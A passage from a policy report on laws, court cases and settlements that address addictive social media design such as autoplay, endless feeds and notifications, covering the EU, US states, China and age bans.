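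Businesses would spend an estimated €678 million a year on compliance. The benefits would exceed this cost even if the benefits estimate were ten times too high. But that estimate also covers subscription traps, hidden fees and misleading sales tactics, so it is not evidence that an off switch for autoplay is worth having.

### Feed laws in New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, and California's Senate Bill 976, signed that September, both forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The laws define the term in nearly the same way, as a feed that recommends or orders other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Both allow search results and chronological lists of posts from accounts the user follows.

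A platform in New York could give a 14-year-old an endless chronological feed with autoplay. Under the KIDS Act, a platform in Europe could give a 15-year-old a personalised feed that didn't rank solely by engagement, but not an endless feed without breaks. There is better evidence that the American approach reduces time spent, since a roughly chronological feed reduced use of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 experiment, although the participants were adults.

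Requiring a parent's consent works well as a default because, under these laws, the protection would stay in place if parents did nothing. An optional safeguard is useless if parents don't turn it on, and hardly any young Americans on Instagram had parental supervision switched on. Parents might consent more often, though, if their children begged them for the normal feed.

Both laws also restrict notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., and California's restricts them during school hours as well. California's law also requires some default settings, such as hiding the number of likes on posts.

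New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, Letitia James, issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025 and accepted comments until 1 December, but had not issued final ones by the end of the year. California's law at first covers only users a platform knows are minors, but from January 2027 platforms must determine whether a user is a minor.

### How the First Amendment limits these laws

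The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to regulate speech, and platforms argue that a ranked feed is speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

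The majority expressly left open whether the same protection applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior, giving them what they seem to want without applying any standards of its own.

California argues that its law concerns this kind of feed. The law restricts the use of personal data to order posts, whatever the posts say, and users can still find every post by searching or by following its author. In the state's view, using a formula to predict what will keep a 14-year-old watching is not expressing an opinion. NetChoice replies that deciding which posts are worth a user's attention is an editorial choice even when software makes it, and that minors also have a right to receive speech. A law that makes the feed less useful could keep teenagers from seeing lawful posts they would have wanted to find.

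X's published code shows why the distinction is difficult to apply. X scores posts mostly by predicted reactions, much like the kind of feed whose protection the Court left undecided. Yet it also boosts some posts by little-known authors and demotes repeated posts by the same author, and its lawyers could describe these adjustments as editorial standards. A feed ranked purely by engagement is probably the hardest to defend as speech. A platform that ranked by quality or bridging would have a stronger claim to protection than X, because it would have decided what kind of post deserves an audience.

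The courts have treated the parts of California's law differently. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the limits on notifications, partly because apps outside the law could still wake a child at night, but let the restriction on feeds stand. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court largely agreed. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so NetChoice could not settle the matter for all its members. But the court blocked the rule on hiding likes because it singled out particular content and California had less restrictive ways to protect children.

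Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits in November 2025. Each company's case requires evidence about how its feed ranks posts, which companies usually keep secret. A company that emphasises its editorial control to win protection may also find it harder to argue elsewhere that its feed merely reflects users' choices.

If a court treats a feed as speech, whether the law survives depends on how strictly the court examines it. A law that targets particular content must usually be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and few laws pass that test. A content-neutral law must serve an important aim without burdening much more speech than necessary. Rules on autoplay might be easier to defend than rules on ranking, because they affect when the next video starts but let the platform choose the video.

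### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. Article 8 forbids algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Article 17 requires companies to offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Companies must also let users select or delete the interest tags used to target them. Article 18 forbids using recommendations to induce internet addiction in minors.

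The rules therefore apply to adults as well as children, and Article 8 goes further than the DFA's off switch. But the rules set no numerical threshold for "addicted", which gives the regulator wide discretion. The fines for breaking several main provisions are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, so the regulator's power to suspend parts of a service is a bigger threat to a company like ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok.

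The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", and companies whose services can influence public opinion must register details of their algorithms with the state. This makes the system a poor model for countries that want to protect users' choices without choosing content for them. Individual provisions might still be worth copying. For instance, letting users delete a tag for dieting could help them get away from a stream of dieting videos without giving officials any say over what replaces it.

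### Age bans

Age bans keep some people off social media but don't change the feed for those who remain. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Facebook and Instagram to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The British government plans a ban for under-16s, which could take effect in spring 2027 if Parliament passes it by the end of 2026, according to 张. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council objected to its effects on free expression and privacy and to the way platforms would check ages.

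A ban on children's social media accounts can protect a 13-year-old more completely than a rule on autoplay, if the age checks work. But in Australia, 16-year-olds can join the same feeds they were considered too young to see at 15, and adults get no new protection. A ban could even reduce the pressure to redesign feeds if companies can say that no children use them.

### Does removing a feature reduce use?

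Schaffner and colleagues found that switching off autoplay shortened viewing sessions and reduced daily viewing among 76 Netflix users. This supports a rule against autoplay, but the sample was small, and the end of a 40-minute episode is a more natural place to stop than the end of a 20-second video. The effect on TikTok could therefore be smaller, or it could be larger because users would have far more occasions to stop.

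The results for notifications are less encouraging. *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker et al., 2024) found no reduction in how long people used their phones or how often they checked them when they turned off notifications for a week. People may check more often on their own when they know the phone won't alert them. Meta's analytics team reported in 2022 that sending only the most relevant notifications reduced visits to Facebook at first, but visits recovered and eventually grew. Fewer interruptions may still be valuable, because a notification at 2 a.m. can wake someone even if they don't then watch anything.

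Some evidence supports breaks too. Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied 280 users of an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening another app they have chosen. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the chosen app. They had installed the delay app because they wanted to cut down on their use of the other one, so a compulsory break would probably have less effect on people who don't want one.

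A regulator that looks only at average effects can also miss large benefits for heavy users. Suppose that in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing autoplay lowers p, the probability of being drawn into another item, by 0.1 for everyone. A user whose p falls from 0.5 to 0.4 avoids about 0.3 unwanted items per session, while one whose p falls from 0.8 to 0.7 avoids about 1.7.

Platforms could quickly test whether default settings matter by removing infinite scroll for a random group of adults, then asking that group and adults who still have it whether they stayed longer than they wanted. Lawmakers could require such a test while they negotiate the Digital Fairness Act. The results would give them better evidence than the impact assessment does.

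### Who has to find the switch?

Most criticism of the DFA concerns its decision to give adults an off switch. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, told The Brussels Times that the Commission was placing all the responsibility on the user while the apps' design undermines personal choice. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) made a similar demand before the Commission published its proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi expects a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy law behind them.

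The Commission seriously considered the stricter option of switching these features off by default for everyone, but rejected it partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the choice by saying that many consumers want the features and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency".

Her argument about consumers is weak, because people who want autoplay could turn it on in a few seconds if it were off by default. Default-off would be expensive for companies mainly if many users never switched the features back on. Some of those users might have mildly enjoyed autoplay, so their inaction wouldn't prove that it had harmed them. But people who leave autoplay on today haven't shown that they want it either, and companies shouldn't count their inaction as consent.

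Respondents to the Commission's own consultation also favoured a stricter default. Among more than 7,500 participants, 78% wanted addictive features off by default for minors and 58% wanted this for everyone (Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*). People who answer a consultation on consumer law are not a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of what most Europeans want, but the Commission can't cite its respondents in support of the off switch.

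Other parts of the DFA should prevent the worst imitations of cookie banners. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 would ban interface designs that undermine compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. A switch hidden seven steps deep in the settings would probably break this rule. Asking someone every evening to turn autoplay back on could count as a repeated attempt to reverse a decision, which the annex bans. These rules would make the switch easier to find and keep off, but they wouldn't prompt users to look for it.

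Optional tools can work for people who use them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), a study of about 2,000 Americans, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some participants a tool for setting their own time limits. Those participants spent 22 minutes a day less on social media and similar apps, or 16%, but the researchers had introduced them to the tool. Suppose that going without autoplay saves an adult 15 minutes a day. Average daily use across the platform would fall by 0.3 minutes if autoplay were on by default and 2% of users switched it off, compared with 10.5 minutes if it were off by default and 70% left it off.

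As a compromise, lawmakers could require platforms to ask every adult once, with two equally prominent buttons, whether the next video should start by itself. People who want autoplay could keep it, and the question would reach those who never open the settings. This would work less well if a platform had to ask about six features in a row, so lawmakers would have to choose the few that matter most.

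Domínguez de Olazábal also raises a legal question that Parliament should settle: if an addictive feature is already unlawful as a manipulative interface or an unfair practice, would adding an off switch make it lawful? If so, Article 17 could leave adults with less protection than the general rules alone.

### Lists that age and words that stay vague

Product teams can invent features faster than legislatures can ban them. Infinite scroll and streaks are easy to name because they have existed for years, but the next equivalent may not have a name yet. Albert, Sax and Helberger therefore called in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a law that could cover the full range of unfair digital practices, including future ones.

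The DFA would let the Commission update the rules in Articles 10 and 17 through delegated acts, which don't have to go through the full legislative process. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but would extend the power to the whole blacklist, including its offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises a constitutional problem, since only Parliament and the member states may decide the essential elements of an EU law. A company could argue in court that banning a new practice is such a decision.

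A general standard stays useful longer than a list of specific features, but people may disagree about what it means. Before the proposals, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) noted that "addictive designs" had no official legal definition. Psychiatrists also disagree about whether heavy social media use is an addiction in the medical sense. The proposals partly avoid that dispute by referring to "compulsive or excessive use", so a regulator need not diagnose anyone. "Excessive" is still vague, because two hours a day might be too much for one 16-year-old and an ordinary way for another to keep in touch with friends abroad.

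Researchers have begun to define addictive design. A study presented in AK Europa's *Why Digital Fairness Act needs tackle addictive design* classifies its logics and features on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Lawmakers can use a taxonomy to see which features belong together, but they also need to know when a feature does harm. Asking users whether they stayed longer than they wanted would help here too, and wouldn't require a fixed limit on hours. Children may be less able to judge this, which is a reason to keep the firmer rules of Article 9 for them.

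Technology companies including Apple, Google and TikTok objected in the consultation on the DFA that existing EU law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* partly agrees, arguing that the 2005 directive should be interpreted as prohibiting designs that exploit behavioural traits to keep people online. If that is right, many of the companies' current products may already be illegal. Yet autoplay and infinite scroll spread across the industry during the two decades the directive has been in force. A regulator relying on the directive must argue each case from general principles, whereas under Article 9 of the KIDS Act it could start by checking whether a child's feed has an end.

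## Lawsuits and settlements over platform design

American courts can act against autoplay or endless scrolling even if no legislature has passed a law that mentions them, because negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable on consecutive days. In August, the company agreed to limit how long teenagers in most of the US can use Facebook and Instagram, though it can still rank the posts they see by engagement.

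### What a plaintiff has to prove

Jurors in the Los Angeles case had to judge how the companies had behaved, because the case was about negligence. Someone hurt by a defective product can often sue without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contained seven yes-or-no questions about YouTube. The two about design were whether YouTube was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming the plaintiff.

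The other five concerned failure to warn, and a single "no" would have ended that claim:

- Did YouTube know, or should it have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
- Did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Would a reasonable company have warned them?
- Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in the harm?

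A company could answer the second claim by publishing a clear warning and leaving autoplay on, but a warning might not be enough to defeat the first.

A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause. If a girl became depressed because of bullying, trouble at home and nights spent on Instagram, Instagram could still be liable for its part.

### Why plaintiffs sue over features

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. If a 14-year-old develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of dieting videos and sues because the videos were harmful, her claim will probably fail under Section 230. A claim that autoplay and an endless feed kept her awake until 3 a.m., whatever was on the screen, is about features the company itself built.

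Companies reply that design can't be separated from content, and they have a point, since nobody would scroll through an endless feed without content. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in the Los Angeles case, rejected this argument. She found substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

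Her reasoning works well for autoplay, which can prolong a session of cooking videos as easily as one of dieting videos. It works less well for rabbit holes, because the harm depends on what the repeated videos contain. Design lawsuits are therefore better suited to compulsive use than to ranking that keeps showing self-harm content to someone interested in it.

Other courts have reached different conclusions about which design claims Section 230 bars. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge overseeing the federal cases, held that it barred claims over endless feeds, missing time limits and algorithms that promote addictive use. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and failure to warn to continue. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar that state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook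 and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

The companies also invoke the First Amendment, as they do against state feed laws. Kuhl rejected that defence too.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

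Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network. Its data showed that she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos. Both companies also pointed to the safety tools they offered.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question, one more than she needed. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which punish malice, oppression or fraud. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

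Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, Huamani reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (2026).

The verdict is weak evidence about how social media affects teenagers in general, because the case concerned one person and nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram. The finding against YouTube looks especially open to doubt if it rests on endless scrolling, since she spent one minute a day on Shorts. But her claim also covered features such as autoplay, and she had been watching YouTube since she was 6.

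Even if the jury was right about the harm, a higher court could overturn the design findings on appeal by reading Section 230 as Gonzalez Rogers did in 2023.

### Cases brought by states and schools

Kaley's was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. It is still the only individual's case to reach a verdict, because companies have settled the others scheduled for trial:

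| Case | Outcome by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kaley v. Meta and YouTube (California court) | $6 million verdict, under appeal |
| Two young plaintiffs v. Meta and Snap (California court) | Settled during jury selection |
| Kentucky school district v. Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok (federal court) | Settled before trial |
| New Mexico v. Meta (state court) | $375 million in penalties, then a $567 million order |
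| States v. Meta (federal court) | Settled during trial, with court approval |

The school district wanted the companies to pay the costs of a mental health crisis among its students. Meta was the last to settle, on 21 May, less than four weeks before the trial date (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). The two young plaintiffs had sued in 2023 over features including endless scrolling and Snapchat's Snapstreaks (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled with one of them on 30 October. Snap settled with both the following Monday (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

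States can avoid the hardest part of an individual's case, which is showing what a platform did to a particular person. New Mexico didn't have to show what Instagram had done to any particular child because it sued Meta under consumer protection law. The jury counted 75,000 violations, and the $375 million penalty works out to $5,000 for each. The penalty can't be attributed to engagement features alone, because the state had also accused Meta of concealing information about child sexual exploitation.

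In August a New Mexico court added the $567 million order, which is meant to repair continuing harm, and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, but a monthly total alone would let a teenager use the app for six hours a day for the first 15 days.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' federal lawsuit, filed in October 2023, accused Meta of drawing young people into excessive use, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on 18 August 2026. They were seeking up to $200 billion, according to *Meta to Pay Up to $18B Over Teen Social Media Use* (Paganini, 2026). Meta settled after the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, began testifying and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

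The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas reached a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), while Florida and New Mexico are not part of the settlement. Meta denied wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day she received it, so its terms are now a court order.

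Meta must pay the 51 jurisdictions at least $12.2 billion, mostly over ten years. It would owe about $5 billion more if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepted equivalent time limits and the most profitable of them paid comparable sums. The $18 billion in many headlines includes Texas.

The main time limits also depend on Meta's competitors:

| Default for users under 18 | Due by late February 2027 | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent rules |
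|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Meta's apps | 1 hour per app and 2 hours in total |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the rules last | 5 years | Until August 2036 |

Meta must also silence most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, hide like counts, and interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.

Only a parent who supervises the account through Meta's tools can relax the time limits. Hardly any parents use those tools, so most teenagers will probably keep the limits.

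The limits have some large gaps. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, which gives Meta a reason to promote longer videos. A teenager can also escape the limits if Meta mistakes them for an adult. The agreement's targets for age checks allow this for up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds if Meta uses a commercial method, and initially up to 14% if it uses its own.

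In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that some teenagers will otherwise open another app. Meta would benefit if its competitors did so, but the argument is reasonable, since some Instagram users seem to have switched apps in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment.

An independent auditor will monitor compliance. Meta pays for the audits but must choose the auditor jointly with the states, so it has less control over these audits than over its DSA audits in Europe. The auditor can demand internal data and messages, and must publish a summary of each final report. If the auditor finds serious weaknesses, Meta must prepare a plan to correct them and get the auditor's approval. The states can go back to court if Meta breaks the agreement, but private individuals gain no new right to do so.

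### Whether ranking must change

Meta can keep its ranking formula, but it must offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Within ten days of identifying a new teen account, and every 90 days after that, it must ask whether the teenager wants this feed, unless they turn the reminders off. It can't preselect an answer, but anyone who ignores the question keeps the personalised feed. Autoplay can also stay on until a teenager or parent turns it off.

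The agreement comes closest to regulating ranking by requiring Meta to maintain measures that interrupt repeated exposure to subjects such as weight, fitness and emotional distress, which Meta says Instagram already has. Otherwise, Meta's system can continue to predict what will keep a 15-year-old watching, as long as it stops after two hours. The campaign group EPIC objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more is needed to address the data practices behind the harm.

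A two-hour limit would mainly affect heavy users. Teenagers average under two hours a day on TikTok, and the heaviest tenth spend over four. If they use Meta's apps about as much, the limit would roughly halve the heaviest users' time and leave most other teenagers' time unchanged. This is a sensible way to target compulsive use, but it would not help a teenager who spends 100 minutes a day on the apps and regrets 90 of them.

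The settlement has gaps, but it gave the states binding design terms 34 months after they sued. The European Commission's case against Meta over addictive design is still undecided after more than 30 months. Results in the US vary by state. A 15-year-old in California will get a daily limit, one in New Mexico will get a monthly limit, and one in Florida will get neither from these cases.

### When liability would change a profitable feature

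A company that cared only about money would change a feature if this saved more in legal costs than it lost in profit. The expected saving is

saving = N · (p · D + L)

where N is the number of claims the change would prevent, p is the chance that a claim leads to a payment, D is the average payment and L is the average cost of defending a claim.

Suppose autoplay for teenagers earns a platform $200 million a year, and removing it would prevent 1,000 legal claims a year. Each claim costs $50,000 to defend and has a 10% chance of leading to a $1 million payment. Removing autoplay would save an expected 1,000 × ($100,000 + $50,000) = $150 million, which is less than it earns, so the company keeps it. If a few successful trials raise the chance of payment to 20%, the expected saving rises to $250 million and the company removes autoplay. A single $6 million verdict can therefore affect the company's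 decision if it helps raise the chance of payment in other claims above the break-even point of 15%.

Delay weakens the incentive to remove autoplay. If the company pays five years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the $250 million is worth only about $155 million today, so the company keeps autoplay. Kaley was 20 when she won, 11 years after she started using Instagram. Removing autoplay alone would also prevent fewer claims, and so save less, if users would have sued over endless scrolling anyway.

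A large payment for past conduct may not change a company's incentives at all. Meta owes the states its guaranteed instalments whether or not its feed improves. They average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general called the settlement "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The payments are small for Meta, but the settlement also requires it to apply time limits, even if they cost it far more than the payments.

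Lawsuits give companies much less financial reason to change the feed for adults than for children, as long as few adults can win such cases. The main cases concern people who used the apps as children, and the Los Angeles jurors had to consider whether the platforms were dangerous to minors. An adult who regrets scrolling until 2 a.m. would face the objection that they knew about autoplay and could have stopped.

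### Internal documents and the reason not to study harm

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process revealed TikTok's limit on lost viewing time and Meta's forecast about its break reminder. Neither company's published EU risk report describes the trade-off between safety and engagement as directly.

Leaks can prompt legal action that uncovers more evidence. According to Newsday, the states began their investigation after newspapers, relying largely on Haugen's documents, reported in 2021 on what Meta knew about harm to teenagers. The investigation let the states use legal powers to obtain material that no whistleblower had copied. But settlements can stop this process. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles but not in the states' trial, and documents that the parties exchange before a settlement may never become public.

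These disclosures also give companies a reason to do less research. A company that stays ignorant can still be liable on some claims, because jurors may consider what it should have known. But punitive damages, which made up half of Kaley's award, require malice, oppression or fraud, and an internal study that executives ignored can help prove it. A company can avoid creating such evidence by never asking teenagers whether they regret their time on the app.

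The settlement partly counters this by requiring Meta to give the auditor data on how well the compulsory pauses work, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. Meta also said it would set up a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing, according to Scientific American. But PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement, so the states probably couldn't use the agreement to make Meta create it.
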